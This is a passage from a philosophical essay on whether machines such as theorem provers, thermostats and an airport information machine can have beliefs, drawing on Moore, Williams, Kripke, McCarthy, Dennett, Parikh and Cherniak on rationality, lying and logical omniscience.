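2. Suppose instead that b is in T. Then Bb is one of the sources. But the premise leads from b to Bb, not from Bb to b, and nothing else supports b. So T contains a sentence that doesn't follow from the sources, and fails.

The premise therefore has one stable expansion, and in it the agent believes that it has no older brother.

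Suppose the agent's mother confesses, and we add b to the premises. The new expansion contains b and Bb, and not-b is gone. Adding axioms to the swan machine, by contrast, can never remove a theorem. Logicians call reasoning *nonmonotonic* when a new premise can remove an old conclusion. Moore's explanation is that what "I believe" refers to, like "here" or "now", depends on its context, in this case the set of beliefs that contains it. The agent's original inference was valid, but its premise that if it had an older brother it would believe so was false before the confession. The swan machine also reasoned validly from a false premise.

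For Moore to call this agent ideally rational, its beliefs must have two properties. They must be sound with respect to the premises, meaning that, given what the agent in fact believes, they are all true if the premises are. They must also be complete, meaning that the agent believes everything that has to be true if its beliefs are true. Moore proves that a set of beliefs containing the premises has both properties exactly when it is a stable expansion of those premises.

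The drawback is that we can no longer check the agent's reasoning one step at a time. The sentence "I don't believe b" is correct only if the agent never comes to believe b, however long it reasons, so no earlier line justifies it. There may also be no unique answer to what a rational agent should believe. A detective whose premises are "if I don't believe that the butler did it, the cook did" and "if I don't believe that the cook did it, the butler did" has two stable expansions, one for each culprit. The single premise "if I don't believe p, then p" has none, because leaving p out forces the agent to believe it, and once p is included, nothing supports it.

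A stranger case is the single premise "if I believe that it will rain, it will rain". One of its stable expansions contains "it will rain", and the agent's only support for that belief is having it. Moore describes this as acquiring a belief and justifying it afterwards. That may be tolerable for a premise about one's own confidence before an exam, where believing can help make the belief true. In a weather forecast, it seems a reason to doubt that the definition captures ideal rationality.

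### Why anyone would study reasoners like these

A type 1 reasoner believes infinitely many tautologies, which Smullyan admits requires something like immortality. He replies that "little things like that don't bother us in the timeless realm of mathematics", and asks us to imagine a reasoner programmed to reach each tautology eventually.

Moore's defence is more substantial. He calls his logic a competence model, a description of what an agent would conclude with unlimited time and memory. Real agents don't match it, but their behaviour ought to converge on it as their resources grow. This is easy to see with the swan machine, which at any moment has printed part of the ideal list and never has to retract anything. I find it less convincing for Moore's own agent. An agent that hasn't yet found its proof of p may conclude that it doesn't believe p, then have to withdraw that conclusion when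 it finds the proof. The detective also has two stable expansions, so there is no single ideal to converge on.

Marchal weakens the idealisation by reading Bp as "p is believable" rather than "the machine believes p". This is his answer to some AI researchers, who object that the principle B(p → q) → (Bp → Bq) leads to a form of omniscience. On his reading, the principle means only that if p and p → q are both believable for the machine, so is q. Believability in this sense is close to implicit belief, and B no longer describes what the machine thinks at a given moment.

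How much the idealisation matters also depends on how we use the standard. Steinberger (2018), in *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, distinguishes directives that a reasoner can follow, standards by which others can evaluate its beliefs, and grounds for praise or blame. "Believe every tautology" is impossible to follow as a directive, and it would be unfair to blame anyone for failing to do so. It works better as a standard of evaluation, just as chess players can measure a game against perfect play without supposing that anyone plays perfectly.

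Economists make a similar trade-off. According to Doyle (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government*, the theory of ideal rationality is central to politics and economics even though it is widely accepted to be a highly unrealistic account of human behaviour, and more realistic theories of limited rationality had not yet been given a satisfactory mathematical treatment. Doyle's ideal agent weighs every possible action and picks the one with the best expected result, so it isn't a theorem prover, but researchers accept its lack of realism for the same reason. That is a good reason to use an idealised model, but it doesn't show that the model idealises the right thing. For the derivation definition, the cases that follow are more worrying than immortality.

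### Cases that the definition lets through

A second swan machine could have the axiom "some swan is not white" in place of "every swan is white". Each machine would then believe the negation of something the other believes, and both would be rational under the derivation definition. Neither could find a bad step in the other's proofs. This result is welcome in one way, because reasonable people do disagree. But the definition would also count both sides as rational in a dispute between a geographer and someone who has "the earth is flat" as an axiom.

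Suppose a machine prints only "Cygnus is white or Cygnus is not white", which follows from any axioms or none. The machine is accurate and consistent, and no discovery about swans could prove it wrong, but it is no use for finding out what colour Cygnus is. It does not qualify as Smullyan's type 1, but only because it prints too few tautologies. We would learn no more about Cygnus from a machine that printed all of them. Even a type 4 machine need not have beliefs about anything except logic and its own beliefs.

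Almost any machine counts as rational by this standard if we can choose its axioms after seeing its output. Suppose a machine has printed a thousand sentences at random. If we list those sentences as its axioms, each one has a one-line proof. To prevent this, somebody must fix the axioms before looking at the printout. That is easy with a machine we have built ourselves, but people don't come with a list of axioms, so a charitable observer could treat every unsupported opinion a person holds as an axiom.

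Requiring the axioms to be true, which is the obvious fix, would make honest mistakes irrational. Suppose a European naturalist had seen thousands of swans, all white, before any European had seen an Australian one, and took it as an axiom that all swans are white. The naturalist would count as irrational because Australian swans are black, but would have counted as rational, with the same evidence and reasoning, if they had been white. Somebody who picked axioms by tossing a coin would also count as rational if the axioms happened to be true. The requirement would also make proofs less convenient to audit, since the auditor would have to know whether the axioms are true as well as whether the proof is valid.

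The stricter requirement that axioms be *well-supported* is hard to apply, because no valid rule determines how many white swans are enough. Doyle (1982), in *Some Theories of Reasoned Assumptions*, argues that an agent in the real world can't expect to have a complete set of axioms. A complete and accurate set may not exist. Even if it did, finding an answer in it might take longer than the agent has, and for most subjects nobody has written one down. Agents therefore jump to conclusions with rules of thumb, such as assuming that a bird can fly unless something suggests otherwise. Doyle considers these rules deliberately unsound. They let an agent form an opinion when it needs to act, but the agent must be ready to correct that opinion.

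The derivation definition counts an agent irrational for following such a rule. But the agent can turn the rule into an axiom, "any bird that I don't believe to be flightless can fly". With Moore's kind of reflection, the agent can then validly derive "this bird can fly". Moore points out that such an axiom implies the agent already knows about every flightless bird. The definition therefore counts an agent as rational for reaching the conclusion from an absurdly overconfident premise, but not for reaching it through a sensible gamble that the agent treats as a gamble.

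### The reply that only the step counts

Defenders of the definition can answer all of these cases by saying that it covers only the step from premises to conclusions. A reasoner needn't be called irrational for starting from a false axiom, just as we don't call a calculator faulty because someone typed in the wrong price. I think this reply is right, and it makes the definition clear and defensible.

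In *Consequence and Normative Guidance*, Steinberger concedes the philosopher Gilbert Harman's point that devising a logic and devising a theory of reasoning are separate tasks. A logic specifies what follows from what. To work out from this how anyone should reason, we need a general principle linking the two, which MacFarlane calls a bridge principle.

The sentences "every swan is white", "Cygnus is a swan" and "Cygnus is not white" can't all be true, but logic doesn't determine which one to give up. The swan machine can never give up an axiom, while a person who drops the first sentence on seeing a black Cygnus breaks no law of logic. So even for the single step, the definition relies on its own bridge principle, that one should keep the premises and accept what follows. That principle isn't part of logic, and it is often bad advice for anyone whose premises might be wrong.

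If the definition covers only the step from premises to conclusion, then "rational" means roughly "makes no invalid inferences". It doesn't cover how people choose premises, when they give them up, or how they decide which consequences are worth working out. A geometer and a conspiracy theorist with valid proofs can therefore count as equally rational, even though they differ in how they arrived at their premises and what would change their minds.

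## Belief as the state behind speech and action

An actor playing Hamlet says things he doesn't believe, and so does an agent that utters "1 = 0" out of spite. We can't describe either case without distinguishing what the speaker says from what the speaker believes, and the assertion definition doesn't allow that distinction. Philosophers who write about human belief usually treat it as a state of the believer that shows in both speech and action. They disagree about how closely this state is connected with speech and with action, and therefore about which machines could have beliefs.

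### Williams's five features of belief

Bernard Williams lists five features of belief in his essay "Deciding to Believe", in *Problems of the Self* (1973). He has in mind plain factual beliefs, such as the belief that it is raining.

1. Beliefs aim at truth. We can call a belief true or false, which makes no sense for a habit. To believe p is to believe that p is true, so a man who recognises that his belief is false thereby gives it up. And anyone who says "I believe that p" is claiming, perhaps guardedly, that p.
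2. The most basic way to express a belief is an assertion. Someone who believes that it is raining says "it is raining". Adding "I believe" does a special job, often that of hedging. A stranger who says "I believe the station is three blocks down" inspires slightly less confidence than one who leaves the first two words out.
3. Asserting p is neither necessary nor sufficient for believing it. Most people never voice most of their beliefs, and people can assert what they don't believe.
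4. Beliefs can rest on evidence. When a woman believes p because she believes q, Williams takes the "because" to be causal, so that one of her states brings about the other. Such chains have to start somewhere, and many start in perception.
5. Beliefs explain actions, given what the person wants. A man who strides onto a bridge shows that he believes it is safe, unless he wants to end up in the river.

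The first feature, that beliefs aim at truth, is the least secure. A Harvard course handout, *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), objects that much of what Williams says about it is also true of supposing. A supposition can be true or false, and to suppose p is to suppose that p is true, yet suppositions presumably don't aim at truth.

### A machine that cannot lie

Williams then describes a machine that has, more or less, the first, second and fourth features. It gathers information about its surroundings through sensors and prints messages, and it has a device that separates its assertions from hypotheses it is only trying out. Some of its internal states cause others by a process at least something like inference, and some lead to printed assertions. At an airport, for example, it might print "the flight to Rome leaves at noon".

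This machine is much better equipped than the swan machine, but Williams denies that its states are beliefs, since they lead directly to the printout. If the machine is in its "noon" state and prints "one o'clock", some part of it has broken. A clerk at the enquiry desk who tells you one o'clock may be confused, or he may want you to miss your flight. The machine can't try to mislead you, because its makers gave it no way of doing so.

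Williams calls the machine's states B-states. He also puts "assertion" in scare quotes, because he thinks our concept of assertion involves deciding to say something that may or may not match what one believes. In his view, full-blown belief requires a will, because a creature that has it must be able to choose to keep quiet about what it believes or say something else. Williams argues that nobody can choose a belief the way they choose their words, because a person who knew she had acquired a belief regardless of its truth could not go on regarding it as true.

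### Knowledge without belief

A B-state can be false, true by accident, or true because of the way it came about. Williams is willing to call the last kind knowledge. He thinks a machine that got the departure time from the airport's own schedule knows when the flight leaves in much the same sense as a clerk does, even though the machine doesn't believe what it knows.

Philosophers have usually assumed that it is impossible to know something without believing it, because they take knowledge to be belief with truth and good reasons added. Williams blames this assumption on what he calls the examiner situation, in which I already know the answer and am checking whether somebody else knows it or only believes it. Far more often, we don't know the answer and want to find somebody who does. When we ask who knows whether the flight is on time, a reliable source is enough.

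He adds a story about two people having an illicit affair. The woman runs in and says, "He knows." It would be absurd for her lover to reply that the man doesn't know because he only heard it in gossip next door and has no good reasons for believing it. "He knows" means that he has found out. Roughly, he has acquired a true belief through a chain of information that starts somewhere near the facts. The airport machine fits this description if we replace "belief" with "B-state".

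The story is good evidence that knowledge doesn't always need good reasons. It is weaker evidence that knowledge doesn't need belief, because the man believes what he has found out, as Williams grants. Only the machine supports that second claim, and a defender of the usual view has two replies. One is that the machine "knows" only in the loose sense in which a door "knows" someone is coming. The other is that the machine does believe that the flight leaves at noon, and that Williams has set the standard for belief too high.

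Alexander's idealised machines fit Williams's scheme rather well, because they obey every order and so can't withhold anything. Alexander wrote about what these machines know, and Williams would probably agree that "know" is a safer word than "believe".

If a keeper who has handled Cygnus typed in "Cygnus is a swan", the swan machine might know that Cygnus is a swan, because a chain of information would run from the bird to the printout. It wouldn't know that Cygnus is white, even if he is, because it inferred this from the false axiom that every swan is white and would be right only by luck.

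### Whether belief requires the ability to lie

Williams draws a conclusion about belief from a plausible point about assertion. If a machine has no choice about what it prints, its printouts are not assertions in the way that a witness's statements are. But the state behind the printout could still be a belief.

If a drug made a woman say aloud, at once, whatever she believed, she could no longer lie or keep a secret. She would still take an umbrella when she believed it was raining, and it would be strange to say that she had stopped believing it. Williams could answer that she still has a will, but that the drug stops it from controlling what she says. In that case, her beliefs don't depend on her being able to lie.

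Another difficulty is that Williams grants dogs beliefs in a "somewhat impoverished sense", although they can't assert anything, sincerely or otherwise. He calls these beliefs impoverished because he thinks we have no firm basis for choosing the concepts with which to describe them, not because dogs can't lie. When a dog pricks up its ears at a footstep, we say it took the visitor for its master. If its master is the President of the United States, we don't say it took the visitor for the President, although the dog has no real grasp of either concept. We choose "master" because having a master explains so much of what the dog does. If dogs can have even impoverished beliefs, the machine's inability to lie can't fully explain why it has none.

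Suppose we give the swan machine the missing ability by adding a routine that prints the negation of its latest theorem whenever a visitor in a red hat walks in. The machine's state and its output can now differ without a breakdown. Hardly anyone would say the routine had turned the machine's states into beliefs, and Williams wouldn't either, because the machine has not decided to deceive anybody. To do that, it would need something to gain from the deception and some idea of what the visitor would think and do as a result. In other words, it would need aims, and states that combine with those aims to explain what it does.

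That is the fifth feature on Williams's list. He says his machine has only the first, second and fourth, but he attributes its lack of beliefs only to the absence of the third. The absence of the fifth seems to explain this better. The machine only prints its information, whereas a creature that also used its information to pursue its own aims would have what it needs to lie.

Williams later defined assertion partly in terms of belief. According to his definition in *Truth and Truthfulness*, quoted in Richard Moran's *Problems of Sincerity* (2005), a speaker asserts p by uttering a sentence that means p, and in doing so either expresses the belief that p or intends the hearer to think that the speaker believes it. By this definition, a machine with neither beliefs nor intentions asserts nothing.

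Moran objects that people often make assertions without doing either. A student in an examination sets out his lecturer's account of the causes of the American Civil War. He doubts the account, but he isn't trying to deceive the examiner about the war or about his own opinions. People who guide others through a proof also make assertions, and these convince by the reasons given, whatever the speaker believes. This second example fits theorem provers well, since anyone who accepts the swan machine's axioms can follow its four lines to "Cygnus is white" without wondering whether the machine believes them. If Moran is right that such steps are assertions, it is a mistake to infer belief from assertion when the machine is proving theorems, which is what logicians built it to do.

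### Kripke's principle and the case of Pierre

With people we do infer belief from speech, all the time and mostly correctly. Saul Kripke (1979), in *A Puzzle About Belief*, writes down the rule we seem to use and calls it the disquotational principle. If a normal speaker of English, on reflection, sincerely assents to "p", then that speaker believes that p. (The name refers to the way the sentence loses its quotation marks.)

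Kripke's principle is the human counterpart of the assertion definition, with three safeguards. "Normal" means that the speaker uses words in the standard way, which excludes somebody who thinks that "swan" means goose. "On reflection" excludes slips and confusion, and "sincerely" excludes lying, acting and irony. Kripke also gives a stronger version, in which a speaker who isn't reticent is disposed to sincere, reflective assent to "p" if and only if she believes that p. This lets us infer that she doesn't believe that p if she isn't disposed to assent to "p" in this way.

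Kripke considers the simple principle self-evident. Part of the reason must be that to assent sincerely is, more or less, to assent to what you believe. Defining belief by the principle would therefore be circular. If we remove "sincerely" to avoid the circularity, we are left with something close to the assertion definition, which fails because actors say things they don't believe.

Kripke's puzzle arises even with an honest speaker. Pierre lives in France and speaks only French. He has heard fine things about a distant city and says "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an ugly part of London and picks up English from his neighbours, without translating it into French. He says "London is not pretty". He doesn't realise this is the city he heard about in France, and he still stands by everything he said in French.

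The French version of the disquotational principle, together with ordinary translation, implies that Pierre believes that London is pretty, while the English version implies that he believes that London is not pretty. Kripke considers the four possible responses.

- We could disregard the French sentence. But Pierre certainly believed that London was pretty before he moved, and he has not changed his mind about anything.
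- We could disregard the English sentence. But if an electric shock wiped out his French and his memories of France, he would be exactly like his neighbours, who believe that London is not pretty. A shock that destroys memories can't give a man a new belief, so he must have had it already.
- If we disregard both, we face both of these objections.
- If we accept both, Pierre has contradictory beliefs. Yet he may be a leading logician who would never let a contradiction pass. He could reflect for years without finding this one, because what he lacks is a piece of information about cities.

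The stronger principle creates a worse problem, a contradiction in our own description of Pierre. Suppose that, having seen so little of London, he declines to assent to "London is pretty". We must then conclude that he doesn't believe London is pretty, and from what he says in French that he does. Kripke offers no solution. *Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* argues that we have no principled justification for ascribing either belief to Pierre, which amounts to defending the third response.

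Kripke agrees that Pierre accepts one sentence and rejects another, but denies that this settles whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. The assertion definition leaves the same kind of question open. Suppose that one of the keepers calls Cygnus "Snowy" and adds that name to the swan machine's language with the axiom "Snowy is not white". The machine now believes the sentences "Cygnus is white" and "Snowy is not white". It finds no contradiction, because nothing in its axioms connects the two names, and it derives that Snowy is not a swan. The definition doesn't determine what colour the machine believes *that bird* to be.

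Logicians can accept this because their theorems concern which sentences the machine asserts, but it matters to anyone who also wants to say what the machine thinks about the world.

### What the swan machine would need for Moore's paradox

The philosopher G. E. Moore (not the Robert Moore who designed the reflective agent) pointed out that it is paradoxical to say "I believe that it is raining, but it is not raining". The sentence doesn't contradict itself, since people can be wrong about the weather, and "Jones believes that it is raining, but it is not" makes sense. Williams attributes the oddity to the speaker implying that it is raining by saying "I believe", and then denying it.

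The swan machine can't do this, because it has no expression for "I believe". Suppose we add the letter B and the axiom Bq, where q is "some swan is not white". The machine can already derive not-q, so it will eventually print "Bq and not-q". If B means "I believe", this is Moore's sentence. But, as Finney pointed out, B is just a letter until the machine has rules for using it.

One possible rule is Smullyan's stability, under which a machine that prints Bq also prints q. A stable machine can't print Moore's sentence without contradicting itself.

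1. Bq and not-q. (Moore's sentence.)
2. Bq. (From 1.)
3. q. (From 2, because the machine is stable.)
4. Not-q. (From 1, and it contradicts 3.)

The companion sentence, "q, but I don't believe q", is what Smullyan's peculiar reasoner believes.

Neither a stable machine nor an unstable one behaves quite like a person. The stable machine contradicts itself, whereas Moore's sentence is absurd without being a contradiction. The unstable machine stays consistent, and if it never prints q, then under the assertion definition it has made a false report about its own printout. For the machine to commit Moore's paradox as people do, printing Bq would have to count as claiming q, not only as reporting that it asserts q. Williams notes that people sometimes use "I believe" to remark on themselves, which is the only use the assertion definition gives B.

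### Ascribing beliefs to explain and predict

Some writers begin with action, which plays no part in Moore's paradox and little in Williams's argument about his machine. Brent Meeker, for example, told Marchal that action was the real test of belief. These writers ask what an observer gains by treating something as a believer.

The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) holds in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. It can be useful even if we have the complete program, since we may not be able to observe the machine's present state, and a simulation may run far too slowly.

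McCarthy's best-known example is a thermostat, to which he ascribes three possible beliefs (the room is too hot, too cold or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He admits that nobody needs this to understand thermostats, and that he says it partly as a provocation. But he also describes a day when the upstairs of his house was too hot, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold up there or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither did, because the cause was a stuck valve. Both possibilities were still sensible to check, and the thermostat didn't have to understand the words "too cold", which are part of our description of it, for the questions to make sense.

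McCarthy gives criteria for judging a whole set of ascribed beliefs, not a rule for identifying beliefs one at a time. The set should include the obvious consequences of its members and change in a reasonable way as information comes in. It should be as consistent as possible, and it should make the machine's behaviour look like a sensible pursuit of its goals. It should also be economical, so that we ascribe no beliefs to stones. If the machine communicates, its assertions should be among its beliefs, unless we also ascribe to it a goal that involves lying.

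Under this criterion, assertion is good evidence of belief, but evidence about the machine's goals can override it. The criterion also reverses Williams's verdict on his airport machine. That machine has no goal that involves lying, so we can take its printouts as expressing its beliefs. If it prints the wrong departure time, an engineer can look for the false belief responsible. McCarthy mentions lying only as a complication that arises with some machines.

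In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes the intentional stance, in which we treat something as a rational agent in order to predict its behaviour. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and then predict that it will act on its beliefs to get what it wants. Anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in quantity this way is, for Dennett, "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

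Dennett's account seems to count far too many things as believers. We could say that a lectern stays put because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it would stay put, and chose the belief and desire to fit. But attributing beliefs and desires to a chess computer lets us predict, without knowing anything about its circuits, that it won't take our knight because it would lose its rook.

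Dennett argues that an observer who could predict people's behavior without attributing beliefs to them would still miss something real. He imagines Martian physicists who can predict a stockbroker's every movement from the particles he is made of. If people are believers only to observers who can't do that, then whether someone has beliefs depends on who is observing. Dennett replies that the broker could have ordered his 500 shares of General Motors with countless different movements of his fingers and vocal cords, and the market would have gone on in the same way. Someone who sees only the particles doesn't see what those possible orders have in common.

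*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett's reply to Dennett, argues on similar grounds against attributing beliefs to a thermostat. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different stimuli. No single chemical explanation covers just those cases, but we can explain them all by saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get some. A single mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, so there are no separate cases for talk of beliefs to unify.

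Dennett doubts that a thermostat's beliefs are about anything very definite. Connected to a different sensor and switch, the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so we can safely ascribe to it only something like "the A is too F". He then imagines giving it an eye that can spot shivering people, enough knowledge of geography to conclude that a room in Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. Each addition makes it harder to find another job the device could do with the same internal organisation, until we can say with some confidence that its beliefs are about heat and about the room it is in.

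On this view, the airport machine has beliefs to some degree. It has sensors, and we can predict that it will print a later time if it learns of a delay. We could make its beliefs more definite by giving it more ways to find out about planes and more actions to take in response. Teaching it to lie would add another action, but one with no special importance.

### Reading belief from choices

Other writers look at what the believer chooses. In *Some Revisionary Proposals About Belief and Believing*, the philosopher Ruth Marcus treats it as common ground that beliefs help to explain actions, along with desires, needs and circumstances. In her best-known example, a man and his dog, both desperate for water in a desert, react in the same way to a mirage. The logician Rohit Parikh retells the story in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?* (2007) and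 finds it hard to deny that the man and the dog share a false belief.

The man can say "there's water over there" and the dog can't, so if they share the belief, it can't consist in saying anything. Parikh treats what people say and agree to as further choices. As with other choices, we can infer a belief from them only if we know what the person wants. For example, taking an umbrella is a sign that you believe it is raining only if you would prefer to stay dry.

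Parikh defines two kinds of belief, one for creatures with or without language and one only for those with it. He calls the first e-belief. A creature with a plan P e-believes p if p is true in every situation relevant to P in which P would work. A dog digging for a bone e-believes that there is a bone under the spot, because digging there works only if there is one.

The definition has an odd consequence for plans that cannot work. Suppose someone plans to get rich by buying high and selling low. This plan works in no situation, so every sentence is trivially true in all the situations where it works. The investor therefore e-believes every sentence, much as the swan machine can derive every sentence when its axioms contain a contradiction.

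The second kind, i-belief, concerns sentences. When an agent reaches a step in its plan of the form "if p, do this; otherwise, do that" and takes the first option, it i-believes p. Parikh's example is Lois Lane, who plans to ask Clark Kent about dinner if she sees him. When Superman lands on her balcony, she doesn't ask, because she doesn't accept the sentence "I am seeing Clark Kent".

Answering a question truthfully is a plan of this form too. The agent works out whether p and then says yes or no accordingly. A liar, Parikh says, works out the answer in the same way and then gives the opposite one. This is a neat reply to Williams. Lying requires belief, but nothing in the account suggests that belief requires lying. The airport machine works out the departure time and prints it, and if its use of the words is good enough to count as having a language, it has i-beliefs. (It is harder to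 guess what Marcus would say, since the machine has nothing like the dog's thirst.)

Parikh has less trouble with Pierre than Kripke does, because he can describe Pierre's choices. Pierre might accept a free trip to the city under its foreign name but pay to avoid a free trip to "London". Kripke would reply that we still haven't said whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. Parikh doesn't think we need a yes or no, because belief in ordinary talk covers both what people do and which sentences they accept, and these can conflict. For example, a woman who hates getting wet might say it is raining but leave her umbrella at home. We may decide from her other behavior that she is irrational, is deceiving us, or has not learned English properly.

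### A theorem prover that only prints

The swan machine is a harder case than the airport machine because it has no sensors and its only action is printing. It may not even have B-states. Williams writes that a B-state, at least about ordinary factual matters, requires a regular connection between the machine's surroundings, its perceptions and its output. Without sensors, the swan machine would print the same lines even if all swans changed color.

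Kripke's principle doesn't apply to the machine either, because the machine isn't a normal speaker of English. It only moves the word "swan" from line to line and doesn't apply it to swans, as a normal speaker would.

McCarthy is the most willing to ascribe beliefs to machines. He discusses programs that store sentences and draw inferences from them, and he hopes that, by his criteria, such a program would believe the sentences built into it. He would be "somewhat embarassed" if a quite different set of beliefs met the criteria equally well. But we could explain the swan machine's printout just as well by saying that it has no opinions about birds, believes only that certain strings of words follow from certain others, and has the goal of printing whatever follows. The airport machine is less open to such a reading, because its printouts change when the planes are late.

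The problem Dennett found with the thermostat is more extreme for this machine. If we replaced "swan" with "teapot" throughout, the machine would run exactly as before. Its states have no connection with swans that could make them beliefs about swans. We also don't need the intentional stance to predict such a small machine, since we can apply its rules ourselves. The stance is more useful for a machine that proves theorems of arithmetic. If we learn that a sentence follows from the axioms, we can predict that the machine will eventually print it, without knowing how the machine will prove it.

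Parikh's definition of e-belief gives the clearest negative answer. Suppose we allow that the swan machine has a plan, which is to print what follows from its axioms. This plan also works in situations where Cygnus isn't white, so the machine doesn't e-believe that Cygnus is white, even if it prints that sentence.

Now suppose that the keepers connect the machine to the gate of a pond reserved for white birds. A tag reader identifies each bird, and the gate opens if the machine can derive that the bird is white. When Cygnus arrives, the machine derives line 4 and the gate opens. The plan is to admit only white birds, and here it works only if Cygnus is white, so the machine now e-believes that he is. If he turns out to be black, the keepers can do what McCarthy did with his heating and trace the mistake to a false belief, in this case about swans. Dennett would want more, since the machine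 still can't see colours, but the word "white" now has some connection with what happens to birds. Only Williams's verdict is unchanged, because the machine still can't lie.

If the keepers unplug the printer, the gate still works, so by Parikh's test the machine still believes that Cygnus is white. On the strictest reading of the assertion definition, however, a machine that has never printed anything believes nothing. If instead the machine prints "Cygnus is white" and the gate stays shut, its words and actions conflict, like those of the woman who leaves her umbrella at home. We would wonder whether she was lying, but we would check the machine's wiring, as Williams would expect.

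## How people reason well without proving theorems

Anyone who learns the axioms of Peano arithmetic is likely to accept them, since they are modest claims such as "every whole number has a successor". If belief were deductively closed, that person would believe every theorem of arithmetic, which Parikh calls absurd. A primary school teacher can accept all the axioms and have no idea whether 2⁶¹ − 1 is prime. The axioms imply that it is, but nobody would call the teacher irrational for not knowing this.

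Nobody is logically omniscient, and it would be unfair to demand that anyone be. It is harder to say what we can fairly demand instead. People who reason well draw conclusions from their beliefs and try not to contradict themselves, but they do both selectively.

### The cost of checking for contradictions

People have far too many beliefs to check them all for consistency with a truth table, even though consistency sounds like a smaller demand than omniscience. A truth table lists every way of making the basic propositions true or false, and a set of beliefs is consistent if all of them are true on at least one line. One proposition needs two lines, and each further independent proposition doubles the number. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak considered someone with 138 logically independent propositions to check, far fewer than the number of beliefs people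 have. The table has 2¹³⁸ lines, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. It would not finish in 20 billion years, which contain only about 10⁴¹ such moments.

A set of beliefs is consistent if even one line of the truth table makes them all true, so a lucky guess can show that they are consistent without a check of every line. Describing a single world was enough for the swan machine's two axioms. According to Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi and Girotto, people do much the same. They imagine one possibility that fits the start of a description and see whether the rest fits too. If it doesn't, they have to look for another, and they find the task harder.

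The shortcut is less help when the beliefs are inconsistent, because then we have to rule out every possibility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains, checking consistency in propositional logic is the satisfiability problem, and no known method solves it in time that grows only as a polynomial (such as n² or n³) in the size of the problem. Most experts expect that there is none. Many also believed the stronger claim that the time must grow exponentially, but an OpenAI model refuted this in October 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, reported that its method solves a standard form of the problem with n propositions in time that grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), which is slower than the growth of a truth table but faster than any polynomial. Cherniak's count of the lines is correct, but it measures the work required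 by only one method, and even the better methods would take too long for people with large belief sets.

Parikh objects to such explanations for a different reason. Complexity theory concerns infinite families of questions, but a person's ignorance usually concerns one question. When Parikh was writing, nobody knew whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, was true. If it is true, some sound formal system has it as an axiom, and its proof in that system is one line long. So the length of a computation can't by itself explain why a particular person fails to believe a particular truth, and we have to look at the reasoner as well. The length of a computation does explain why no reasoner could rely on a general routine for staying consistent.

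### Beliefs in separate files

At least ten years before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures. They also knew that a clear spot means no bacteria are growing there. But they didn't consider that moulds might release something that stops bacteria. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, suggests that they had filed the first belief under laboratory nuisances and the second under microbiological theory, and so never thought about both at once.

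The explanation relies on a model of memory that was standard in psychology. Short-term memory holds about six items, each for less than half a minute unless the person repeats it. Long-term memory has no practical limit, but the beliefs in it are more or less dormant. A person can infer something from two beliefs only by bringing both into short-term memory. To find them, the person searches a few files in long-term memory, never all of it.

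Cherniak's other example is Smith, who holds a lit match over a petrol tank to see whether it is empty. Smith knows that flames ignite petrol, knows that the match is lit, and wants to live. But he wanted light, so he searched his memory under "means of illumination" rather than "means of ignition".

Smith has done nothing irrational under the derivation definition, because he made no invalid inference. If we add deductive closure, Smith is irrational, but so is the teacher who has never thought about 2⁶¹ − 1. We want a standard that Smith fails and the teacher meets, and Cherniak's *minimal rationality* is one attempt. It requires an agent to make some of the inferences that would help it choose suitable actions and to remove some of the inconsistencies that arise among its beliefs, but not necessarily all of either.

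"Some" is deliberately vague. Cherniak's *Feasible Inferences* argues that to predict what people will do, we need a separate theory of which inferences they will find feasible. Such a theory could differ from one kind of creature to another. Simon Evnine's *The Universality of Logic* replies that there is a limit to how much it can differ, because all rational creatures share some logical abilities, and no correct theory could rank those as too hard for them. Evnine seems right that there is a minimum. If a man accepted "Cygnus is a swan and Cygnus is white" but could never see that Cygnus is white, we would doubt that he understood "and". But Smith easily meets this minimum. His mistake was one of attention. Out of countless consequences, he missed the one on which his life depended, and he could not have identified it from any list of valid rules.

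### What people believe and what they are committed to

Dennett's intentional stance, which credits people with the beliefs they ought to have, has trouble with students. A first-year student who wants to do well, and who believes that one should give correct answers, ought to get full marks in a logic exam. Jago, in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, points out that few do. Jago proposes a limit: we should not ascribe to agents beliefs that they could not assent to, given their cognitive limitations. (The limit must be meant for creatures with language. Jago is happy to say that a chicken believes that going to the farmer is a way to get fed, and no chicken assents to anything.)

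A defender of closure can reply that it is meant to describe what people are *committed* to, not what goes on in their heads. If a woman judges that every swan is white and that Cygnus is a swan, and then denies that Cygnus is white, we can show her the four-line proof. We expect her either to accept the conclusion or to give up a premise, and if she does neither, we think she has made a mistake. This is a good reply, and Jago accepts it. An agent's commitments then set an upper limit on what it believes, and the judgements it has made set a lower limit. For example, when the swan machine has printed only its two axioms, it believes at least those two sentences and at most everything that follows from them.

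Jago doesn't think classical logic gets even the commitments right. The sentence "if p then q, or if q then r" is a tautology, because its first half is true whenever q is true and its second half is true whenever q is false. By classical logic, even deciding what to have for tea commits you to "if Cygnus is white then it is raining, or if it is raining then Rome is in France". A single contradiction would also commit you to every statement. Jago therefore wants a logic of commitment in which premises must be relevant to their conclusions and a contradiction doesn't entail everything.

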